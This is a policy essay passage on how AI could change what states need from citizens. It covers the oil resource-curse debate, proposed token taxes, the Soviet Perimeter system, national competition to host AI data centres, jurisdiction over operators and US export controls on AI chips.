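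Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries which depend on oil may have been different from the start. An oil producer with weak courts and little industry will rely on oil for a large share of its exports, and it may also be a dictatorship, without the oil having caused the dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and tested whether growing reliance on resources made each country less democratic than it would otherwise have been. They found no such effect, and in many of their tests resource income was associated with more democracy. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, when it was already a major oil producer.

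Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They concede that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but they find a clear harmful effect from about 1980. They argue that this is because governments took control of the oil industry in developing countries in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, so rulers could not live off it.

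This seems the most plausible reading of the dispute, although it rests on a few decades in which much else changed. It is also narrower than the popular idea of a resource curse. Andersen and Ross mainly study whether dictatorships become democratic. Norway had universal suffrage more than half a century before it found large oil fields, and it has stayed a democracy. Oil money seems to help existing autocrats stay in power more than it helps new ones overthrow established democracies.

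### Would income from AI resemble income from oil?

The comparison depends first on who would receive the income. Most countries don't have a leading AI company. If a French insurer replaces its clerks with an American model, France loses the clerks' income tax, while much of the profit goes to the United States. The French government would be poorer and need its remaining taxpayers more. The rentier argument applies better to a state that owns AI firms or can tax them heavily. In this respect, most countries would resemble oil producers before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept the profits.

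Another difference between oil and AI is that AI could take over part of the work across the whole economy. An oil field employs few people, but an oil state still needs people to drive taxis and keep accounts. On the other hand, an oil state can sell nearly all its oil abroad, whereas an AI company that sells to local households needs customers with money to spend.

Some researchers are already working on how to tax such income. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in the position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, expect governments to lose revenue as AI replaces workers, and warn that states living off AI capital could neglect their citizens as rentier states do. They use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of national income:

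(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. With ε at 0.5, raising α from 40% to 90% lowers the ceiling from 46% to under 10%.

Their remedy is a *token tax*, a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process, and AI companies bill customers by the token. If the tax is 10% and a customer's tokens cost $1, the AI company pays the government 10 cents. The country where the customer uses the model collects the tax, so an AI company cannot avoid the tax by moving its data centre to a tax haven. Irwin and colleagues see this as the main advantage for countries without AI companies of their own.

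AI companies would have an incentive to report fewer tokens than they sold. To catch this, the company that runs the data centre would first check the count against its own logs. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil tax. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods do not yet work reliably, which for now leaves only the audits, the method companies would resist most. A firm that runs a free model on its own computers could escape the tax altogether. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services, so Irwin and colleagues propose that a group of countries introduce the tax together.

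A more basic problem is that the tax would miss much of the automation that destroys the income-tax base. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, because taxing businesses could discourage investment. A family that asks a chatbot for holiday tips would pay the tax, but the French insurer would pay nothing on the tokens it uses in place of its clerks, since these are a business expense.

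Even a token tax that worked perfectly would solve only the shortage of money. A government funded by it would depend on AI use and could become the kind of rentier state that Irwin and colleagues want to prevent. Because the tax falls on consumers, the government would still have some interest in their prosperity. But if most of them lived on state benefits, it would mainly be taxing money it had just paid out. This may be why Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such laws early, while voters still have economic weight.

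### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Taxes and schools show how rivalry changed what governments needed from people. Writers on AI often use a Soviet system called Perimeter, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", as an example of a state handing a military decision to a machine under pressure from a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites it as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Perimeter used no AI in today's sense, and its designers automated less than the nickname suggests.

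What outsiders know comes mostly from interviews with former Soviet officers and engineers, among them Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system. David Hoffman (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, and Nicholas Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article in the magazine *Wired*, give similar accounts. Engineers began work in the 1970s, and the system entered service in 1985. In normal times it was dormant. In a crisis it worked roughly as follows:

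1. A senior official switched it on.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, pressure and earth tremors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they registered any, the system checked whether it could still reach the military leadership. If it could, it left the decision to them.
4. If it could not, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers went ahead, special rockets would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

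The machine therefore determined whether an attack had happened and whether the leaders were dead or cut off, while people decided when to switch it on and whether to launch. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners also considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. It is doubtful how much the duty officers' approval would have added, because they would have been underground, cut off from their superiors, with little information except what the system gave them. If they simply followed the procedure, the decision to launch had been delegated even though a human gave the final order.

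Perimeter was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could strike back after a surprise attack on Moscow. American missiles launched from submarines could arrive within minutes, and Soviet leaders feared that they would die before they could give an order. A leader who saw a warning on the radar would otherwise have had to launch at once or risk losing the chance, but Perimeter let him switch the system on and wait to see whether the warning was genuine. Yarynich described this as a safeguard against hasty decisions. One false alarm came in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong.

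Fear of a first strike is a convincing explanation for Perimeter, and more convincing than the usual idea that rivals automate to act faster, because the system gave people more time. Its design makes little sense for any purpose other than retaliation by a country whose leaders have been killed, and saving money on staff is not a plausible motive. However, the Soviet Union kept the system secret, and a threat of certain retaliation deters only an enemy who knows about it. Moscow therefore seems to have wanted Perimeter at least partly to reassure its own leaders. The former officers also had reason to present their work as prudent, and historians cannot fully check their accounts against Soviet archives.

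The United States had the same fear and dealt with it differently. President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, with a general on board who could take over if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. It also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but no sensor system to pass on the authority to use them. Rivalry gave both governments a reason to move the decision away from the leader, but it did not determine whether the decision went to a machine or to another person.

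Modern AI could make a system like Perimeter more attractive, because it can process far more information than a set of sensors, but it would not necessarily make the system safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Kenneth Payne's argument that an AI system built to treat the other side as perfectly rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that American and Soviet officials avoided. Perimeter could not make that kind of mistake, because it did not assess the enemy's intentions. It only checked whether bombs had gone off and whether anyone answered.

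### Losing the soldier and the taxpayer together

Most past changes removed one reason for a state to need its citizens but left others in place. In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age to 18, largely because it was conscripting 18-year-olds for Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. This suggests that a right can outlast the need that produced it, since voters can punish politicians who try to take the vote away. But the government still needed those young people as workers and taxpayers.

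Oil states need little tax from their citizens but still have to find soldiers and police. Some have avoided even that. Tilly observed that many newer states got their weapons and military expertise from abroad, without bargaining with their own population, and that their armies often came to dominate politics. A monarchy with oil money and a foreign protector is probably the closest historical parallel to a state that relies on AI for both revenue and force. But such a monarchy still needs the loyalty of its own officers and officials, who can change sides or refuse to fire on a crowd.

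The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that AI would remove these remaining protections too. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects millions of unemployed people to have time to protest constantly, and governments to suppress the protests because the state could not otherwise function. Countries that tried to preserve civil liberties would be at a disadvantage against those that restricted them. Wiblin pointed out that people who can bring a government to the point of collapse still have some power. Whether they could keep it depends mainly on who controls the police. If AI systems replaced human officers, protesters could no longer hope that some officers would refuse orders.

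## Why governments compete to attract AI data centres

A country without a leading AI company can still earn money from AI by hosting data centres. American technology companies alone will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (2026), by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Governments compete for a share of this spending with tax breaks, discounted electricity and faster permits.

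### What a host gains and gives up

The most obvious gains from hosting AI data centres are construction spending, jobs and tax revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this tax revenue could become essential if AI reduces income tax receipts. A host government can also make operators pay for power plants and grid upgrades. Local firms get quick access to compute, and the armed forces can run AI models within the country. Governments can also inspect and regulate a company more easily if it has spent billions on a local site than if it serves the country from abroad.

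Some governments justify spending on AI data centres by citing competition with other countries. Canada's compute strategy presents domestic infrastructure as the only way to "ensure that Canada stays competitive", according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). But the World Bank advises governments to weigh the costs and benefits of promoting data centres at home, because compute is easy to trade across borders.

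In return, the host gives up electricity, water and land, often tax revenue, and sometimes part of its planning or environmental review. Harvard researchers found that 403 of the largest American data centres used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity in the year to April 2025, about as much as Denmark, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity* (2026). Data centres can use a much larger share of the electricity in small countries. Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* (2026) puts their share at 19.5% in Singapore and 8.2% in Ireland.

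Virginia has more data centres than any other American state. In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the state legislature's audit commission found that most of their economic benefit came from construction. A typical project employed about 1,500 workers at its peak, but the finished building needed only about 50 full-time staff. Most of the buildings used no more water than a large office block, though a few used much more. Tax revenue lasted longer than the construction work, and in five localities with established data centres it ranged from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. If other places resemble Virginia, a government that offers a long tax holiday gives up the longest-lasting benefit of hosting data centres.

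Investment can also arrive late or not at all. Phillips-Robins and colleagues praise the speed of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where the first phase was running within about 16 months. But the full site, originally due in March 2026, may not have all its power until mid-2027, according to Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026). OpenAI and its partner Oracle also abandoned an expansion of nearly a gigawatt after OpenAI's cash-flow forecasts changed. A government that had built power lines for the expansion would have had to find another customer for them.

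### The Carnegie model: time matters most

To find out what makes a country attractive, Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a new 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's GB200 chips. In the model, a large cloud company owns the data centre and pays for it out of its own profits. The model covers Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

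For each country, they estimate the cost of chips, construction, cooling, electricity, maintenance and staff, as well as taxes and how many months the site takes to start operating. They assume that a site earns the same in every country, at first $10 an hour per GB200, with the chips in use 70% of the time. They also assume that this price falls as better chips appear and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. The value of the site is its income minus its costs over twelve years, plus an estimate of what the business is worth at the end. Because money received later is worth less, they discount future amounts by about 6% a year after inflation.

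An American site is worth roughly $10 billion by this method. The table shows how much of that value various changes would destroy.

| Change at the American site | Loss, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | 877 |
| Delay of one year | 543 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 441 |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | 338 |
| Delay of three months | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
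| Higher cooling costs in a hot climate | 60 |

Delaying an AI data centre by one year costs about 5.5% of its value, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Electricity matters less than many people expect because it takes up less than 5% of the data centre's revenue, and most of the investment goes to chips and other computing equipment, which cost about the same everywhere.

The figure for delay follows almost directly from the discount rate. If all income and costs arrive a year later, their present value falls by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%. With a discount rate of 3%, the loss would be about half as large, and with 10%, about 9%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention another reason for haste, which the calculation leaves out. A developer whose data centre opens sooner can train better models and win customers from its competitors, so a year's delay could cost it far more than 5.5%.

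### How the country ranking changes

The UAE ranks first, and a site there is worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, which ranks second. Finland and Canada follow, with India fifth and Germany last. This order largely reflects construction times. A project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to connect AI projects first. Many American developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by installing gas turbines on site.

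A change of a year or less can move a country several places.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| American projects take nine months less | The United States rises to first |
| American projects take a year longer | The United States falls to fifth |
| Indian projects take a year less | India rises to second |
| Emirati projects take 18 months longer | The UAE falls to fourth |
| Short war in the Gulf | The UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States |
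| Long war in the Gulf | The UAE falls to sixth, 7.8% behind the United States |

The war scenarios reflect the fighting with Iran in 2026, during which Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In the long-war scenario, construction takes a year longer, building costs other than computing equipment rise by 20%, and insurers charge 1% of the investment each year. The UAE ends up lower than it would after an 18-month delay alone. Insurance and shipping costs together hurt the UAE more than another six months of delay would, so time dominates less in a dangerous region than the paper's headline suggests.

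The ranking is less certain than the general finding about time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-low confidence in the construction times outside the United States. Their estimate for grid-connected sites in India, for example, relies mainly on two projects by one company. The construction times also start only when a project has its main permits, so a country that takes years to issue those permits looks better than it should.

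The assumption that revenue is equal across countries is an even greater weakness. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, which is more than the UAE's lead over the United States. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked rental prices for older chips, prices in most countries were within 10% of each other, but South Korea's were 23% higher. Even a 10% difference in revenue could reorder the top half of the table. If South Korean operators earned 23% more, their slow construction would hardly matter.

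Power may also matter more at larger sites. In *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands*, the RAND Corporation examined 31 possible American sites for one-gigawatt data centres, ten times the size of the one in the Carnegie model. It found that power plants and grid connections would cost about as much as constructing the data centre. This is consistent with the Carnegie figures, because chips cost several times as much as the building. But a site cannot open without enough power, so at this size a power shortage is much the same problem as a delay.

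The model omits China, where its assumption that chips cost the same everywhere would not hold. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that building a 400-megawatt data centre costs $1.6 billion less in China. But export controls imposed by the United States, its rival, matter more for China than the local price of labour or electricity, because they force Chinese operators to use domestic hardware. Huawei's leading system has nearly twice the computing speed of Nvidia's, but costs about three times as much and draws about four times the power.

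### The World Bank model: trust can outweigh cheap power

In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (July 2026), Lokshin asks whether poorer countries with cheap electricity could export compute. His model covers 85 countries, each with its own production cost and capacity limit. Buyers choose the cheapest supplier after adding the costs of buying from abroad.

The model includes two such costs. One is network delay, which matters when a user is waiting for an answer but not when a developer trains an AI model. Lokshin treats delay as if part of the compute were lost on the way. The other is a "sovereignty premium", an extra cost that depends on how much the buyer's country distrusts the seller's.

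Computing equipment accounts for about 90% of the cost of a unit of compute and sells at a world price, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Suppose a unit costs $100 in one country and $115 in another. A buyer who distrusts the cheaper country enough to pay 20% extra to avoid it will choose the more expensive one. In Lokshin's results, distrust between developing countries and the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) eliminates nearly all the exports that cheap power would otherwise make possible.

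Finance can have the same effect. If a local company in a developing country pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a large Western cloud company, each hour of chip use costs it about $0.29 more. That is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing economies, although their costs are average.

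This pattern may have causes other than distrust. The World Bank reports that high-income countries had 77% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent space to several customers, but these countries also have more customers, and operators may simply build near them. The data listed in Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) include scores for the rule of law and regulation, but do not directly measure how much extra buyers pay to avoid a country they distrust, so the exact size of distrust's effect is uncertain. Still, another World Bank paper, *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), also finds that institutions, policy and risk influence where cloud services develop.

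### Where the two models differ

Both models imply that a government gains little by making electricity slightly cheaper, because most of the money is spent on equipment sold at a world price. The models are not fully independent evidence, since both take construction costs from the same index, published by the consultancy Turner & Townsend. Each model also omits something the other emphasises. The Carnegie model assumes the same revenue in every country, so it ignores sales lost to buyers' distrust. Lokshin's listed data include neither taxes nor construction times, so his model cannot be used to estimate what a country would gain by building faster.

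They also assume different market conditions. In the Carnegie model, compute sells for much more than it costs to produce, so the owner mainly wants to start selling soon. Lokshin examines a market where prices just cover costs, so small cost differences decide who gets the business. The Carnegie model better describes today's shortage of compute. But the World Bank's *Data as a Commodity* argues that cloud services are becoming standardised and providers increasingly compete on cost. If that happens to AI compute too, countries that rely on speed alone could lose their advantage.

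Finance links the two models. By the same calculation as before, a company that discounts future income at 16% instead of 6% loses about 14% of a project's value if the project is delayed by a year. Slow permits would therefore hurt a local firm in a poor country far more than they would hurt Google. A government can avoid most of this problem by inviting Google to build the data centre, but then it depends on Google.

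### Three national offers

**Brazil** cuts taxes on qualifying data centre equipment under a law known as REDATA, which President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed on 15 September 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *As Americans turn against data centers, Brazil offers tax breaks*, Fortune). High federal import taxes had made large data centres more expensive to build there than elsewhere in the region.

Lokshin's figures show why such taxes matter. If equipment makes up 90% of the cost of compute, a 20% tax on it raises the total cost by 18%, which is nearly the whole cost difference between the cheapest and most expensive countries. Brazil's electricity also costs less than half the American price, and almost 87% of it comes from renewable sources.

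It is too early to measure what REDATA has achieved. Much of the investment in Brazilian data centres came before the law. Amazon has invested more than $3.8 billion since 2011, and Microsoft announced another $2.7 billion in 2024. Osmonbekov attributes most of the growth in Latin America to local demand. Companies that would have built in Brazil anyway will now pay less tax. Officials disagree about whether new data centres will raise electricity bills.

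**India** has announced a more generous offer, a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it could save the owner of a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about the same benefit as opening a year sooner. Their ranking uses India's normal tax rate because the holiday was not yet in force in June 2026 and its conditions were unclear. On optimistic assumptions, including the holiday could lift India above the United States in the ranking. A large enough tax break can therefore be worth as much to owners as an earlier opening, but at great public expense.

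American companies would still owe American tax on their worldwide profits, so some of the money India gave up could go to the United States Treasury instead of making India more attractive. Building a year faster would also lift India above the United States in the model, without giving up any tax. But this would be hard, because a new power line between Indian states typically takes 30 to 36 months, and disputes over land often add years.

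**Trinidad and Tobago** has signed agreements with American technology companies that clear the way for data centres, according to GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers*. The country has natural gas, which generates nearly all its electricity, and several undersea cables link it to North and South America. Critics doubt that a nation of 1.5 million people can supply enough power and water.

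The announcement promised more than 5,000 jobs. At Virginia's rate of about 50 permanent staff per building, that would require about a hundred data centres. Most of the jobs would probably be in construction or in other businesses that benefit from the investment. The agreements are only a first step, and the promised benefits depend on what the companies build. However, American operators could solve the problems of finance and trust that Lokshin describes, because they have cheap capital and their own customers.

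### Is this a race to the bottom?

GZERO Media compares the competition for data centres to small countries' use of low taxes to attract banks and offshore finance. In a race to the bottom, each government undercuts the others until the winner has given away most of what it hoped to gain. For example, if two countries would each gain $100 million from hosting the same data centre and the company has no preference between them, they will raise their offers towards $100 million, and the winner will keep almost nothing.

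Now suppose one of the countries can open the site sooner, which is worth $40 million to the company. Its rival can offer at most $100 million, so the faster country only has to offer slightly more than $60 million and keeps nearly $40 million. In the Carnegie model, opening an American site a year sooner is worth $543 million to the owner. A government that can provide such speed could demand taxes, clean power or payments for the grid in return, instead of offering subsidies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend this kind of bargain.

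Speeding up data centre projects would not end the competition between governments, because other governments can do the same. Some ways of speeding them up harm nobody. People in the industry say that two thirds of data centre requests disappear when developers have to pay for a place in the grid connection queue, and serious projects then move forward. Other shortcuts harm people living nearby. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran gas turbines at its Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee before it had the formal air permits. If governments compete by tolerating this, they will undercut each other on pollution controls instead of taxes.

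Competition for data centres has a limit that competition for offshore finance lacks, because every data centre takes electricity from a grid that other people use, whereas a bank can register thousands of companies at one address. According to Computer Weekly, the International Data Center Authority found that public opposition tends to grow once data centres use about 5% of a country's electricity, and that governments then move from incentives to regulation. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the most generous offers will come from countries with few data centres, while countries with many become more selective. In the United States, where data centres use about 6% of the electricity and local opposition is growing, some lawmakers want to tax their electricity use.

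### Does hosting lead a government to delegate?

Winning a data centre does not in itself put AI in charge of any government decision. Some of Malaysia's data centres serve customers in Singapore, and a site that trains models for an American company may do no work for its host country. Conversely, an English council could use a planning tool that runs on computers abroad, if the law allowed it to send the data there. To show that hosting data centres leads governments to hand more decisions to AI, researchers would have to find that governments hand over more after data centres open than similar governments without them.

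Hosting data centres could also encourage governments to delegate decisions to AI in less direct ways. A government that has spent heavily on attracting data centres has a reason to want them used, and its own ministries are the easiest customers to recruit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the UAE has tried to subsidise demand as well as supply, with unclear results. A company that builds a data centre may also sell the host government AI software as part of the deal. Officials who already have the software may then try it on tasks they would never have bought it for.

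There is stronger evidence that hosts become dependent on the companies that build for them. NYU DRI's *The Infrastructure of Intelligence Is the New Development Divide* describes packages in which one provider supplies the infrastructure, software and services. These packages are quick to introduce and cheap at first, but hard to leave. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* describes a conflict between exporters who want to make switching expensive and importers who want AI free from foreign pressure. Local data centres do not solve this problem. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that even customers of the major cloud platforms lost access to some models when American export controls applied to the supplier.

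Rivalry between the United States and China strengthens this dependence. Washington promotes American AI equipment and software abroad partly because countries that adopt them will find it harder to switch to Chinese alternatives. China finances data centres in Kenya and elsewhere. A small host therefore has more offers, but it may be able to choose only once. Trinidad and Tobago, which has no AI rival of its own to fear, wants economic growth and would have reason to attract foreign investors even if the United States and China were on good terms.

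If a year's delay costs a company half a billion dollars, a government competing for data centres might also let AI systems assess their permit applications to speed up approval. But the longest delays usually come from grid connections and equipment shortages, which faster approval would not fix. Transformers, for example, can take more than two years to arrive in North America.

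## Why governments do not want rivals to host the data centres they rely on

A country can profit from hosting data centres without using them for anything important, but a government that relies on AI for its own decisions has to consider who could stop the machines or read the data on them. If PlanAssist went offline, Barnet's planners could go back to writing their own reports, but an army that had let software select its targets for ten years might no longer have enough analysts to do the job.

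### Four ways to interfere with a data centre

A foreign state's power over a data centre depends on where the building stands, who runs it, who makes its chips and whether weapons can reach it.

| What a foreign state can do | What gives it the power | What the user can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the site or switch it off | The site is on its territory | All service from the site, at once |
| Order the operator to hand over data or drop a customer | The operator has its headquarters there | Secrets, or the service |
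| Withhold chips | It controls the technology needed to make them | New and replacement capacity |
| Attack the site | Its missiles, drones or hackers can reach it | The site, and any data without a copy elsewhere |

A host state can close a data centre in an afternoon with a few police officers, whereas withholding chips takes years to have its full effect because chips already installed keep running until they wear out or become obsolete.

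Encryption gives partial protection against the operator's home state. If a customer encrypts stored data and keeps the key, the operator has nothing readable to hand over to that state. But a computer normally has to decrypt the data to run a model on it. Some recent AI chips can hide data from the operator during processing, though encryption cannot stop the operator from switching the machine off.

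Operators sometimes stop serving a customer because of a law made in neither the operator's country nor the customer's. In July 2025 the American company Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

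### When two states claim the same data centre

Under the *territorial principle* of international law, a state may regulate what happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the *nationality principle*, it may also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. An American company's data centre in Ireland therefore falls under both Irish and American authority.

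This led to a long dispute over a Microsoft data centre in Dublin. In 2013 American investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for emails stored there. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant did not apply to a server in Ireland. The US government replied that Microsoft was an American company and could retrieve the emails from within the United States. Ireland told the courts that it had not given up its sovereignty, and pointed to a treaty under which the United States could request the evidence.

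An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. In 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control wherever they store it. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot. But the act did not cancel Ireland's claim. Under European data protection law, a foreign court order alone does not justify handing over personal data, so a company can break one law by obeying the other. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent, but said this had never happened.

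China has also passed laws that make its companies comply with official requests for data held abroad, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls a data centre's operator a "jurisdictional hook", because a government can use it to exert authority over a data centre in another country. Whether an order succeeds depends on the government's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states. Microsoft would find it hard to defy a US order for data held in Ireland, because it has far more to lose in the United States, but only the Irish police can physically enter the data centre.

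### Who runs data centres outside the United States?

Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how common such hooks are. They searched 193 countries and found 775 data centre projects outside the United States, spread across 123 countries. They asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They then reviewed the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. The data end in the third quarter of 2024 and cover existing and planned projects worth $360 billion.

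Few projects publish their computing capacity, so the researchers used investment value as a proxy. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
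| Company from the host country (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | negligible | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run less than a fifth of the projects, but these account for nearly half of the total value, so they evidently include many of the biggest. American companies were the only source of operator-linked investment in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only source in eight. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had investment from both.

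The greatest weakness of these figures is that many planned data centres have no announced operator yet. The American share of value stays at 48% if none of the unidentified operators is American, but rises to 84% if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%. China also underreports its own data centres, and a fuller count would lower the American share. The search prompt may also have favoured well-publicised deals with large foreign companies.

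Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value. This figure adds the American and Chinese shares, but the Chinese share includes Chinese companies' data centres in China, so the correct figure for their dataset is between 48% and 53%. They also estimate that the US government could claim jurisdiction over 76% of the world's compute, which is the 54% located in the US plus 48% of the remaining 46%. This estimate is very rough because the 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the huge sites of the largest cloud companies, and the 48% comes from a mixed sample of announced projects.

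Even so, the study indicates that many governments that build data centres in the name of sovereignty let Americans run them, and that every AI project whose chips it could identify used at least some American designs. It does not show what the data centres are used for, so a site that stores holiday photos counts as much per dollar as one that runs a ministry's AI.

### How the United States controls chips

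Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The United States protects this lead with export controls on advanced chips. The controls also apply abroad, so a company in Taiwan or Malaysia may need an American licence to sell or pass on a chip that contains American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences.

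In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, France and Germany, had more or less unrestricted access to American chips. Most other countries faced caps. About 25 adversaries, already under American arms embargoes, could import practically none.

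The basic cap for a middle-tier country was equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips up to 2027, although companies that met security conditions could import more. The rule also limited where American cloud companies could build. To qualify for a general authorisation, a company had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. These quotas were meant to keep the most important compute at home or with allies, since a rule aimed only at keeping chips from China would not have needed them.

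Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that the rule burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-class.

The administration then relaxed controls on China itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of those to American customers and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. President Trump had also demanded a quarter of the proceeds for the US government. The policy is hard to explain by rivalry alone, since a government that cared only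 about holding China back would not let it buy better chips in return for a share of the revenue.

### The rules since November 2026

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. A new BIS rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

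That unit multiplies a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832, and the threshold equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, 750. That is far fewer chips than developers need to train the largest models, but enough to provide AI services to a large company.

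Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The arrangement needs a US licence because the parent company is in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the control can apply even if the chips arrived years before the data centre began renting them to such a customer. Splitting the contract between linked sites doesn't avoid the rule, which counts them together. The rule also covers middlemen that train models for Chinese companies, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Operators that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, so the operator would have to comply with both governments' rules.

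The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a high risk that chips will be passed on to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for companies with American headquarters or parent companies, provided the supplier reports the shipments. The exclusion gives data centre operators already under American authority an advantage over local competitors. It is unclear from the rule alone how much it reflects security and how much commerce.

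The rule formally rescinds the diffusion rule, including its tiers. But about 40 countries already needed licences before November, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the United States still treats countries differently. It may also have exceeded its legal powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

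### China and the European Union

Other governments see these controls as a reason to depend less on the United States, and China has gone furthest. Foreign cloud companies generally cannot run their own services there, so Amazon and Microsoft work through Chinese operators. A 2021 law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the authorities had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete.

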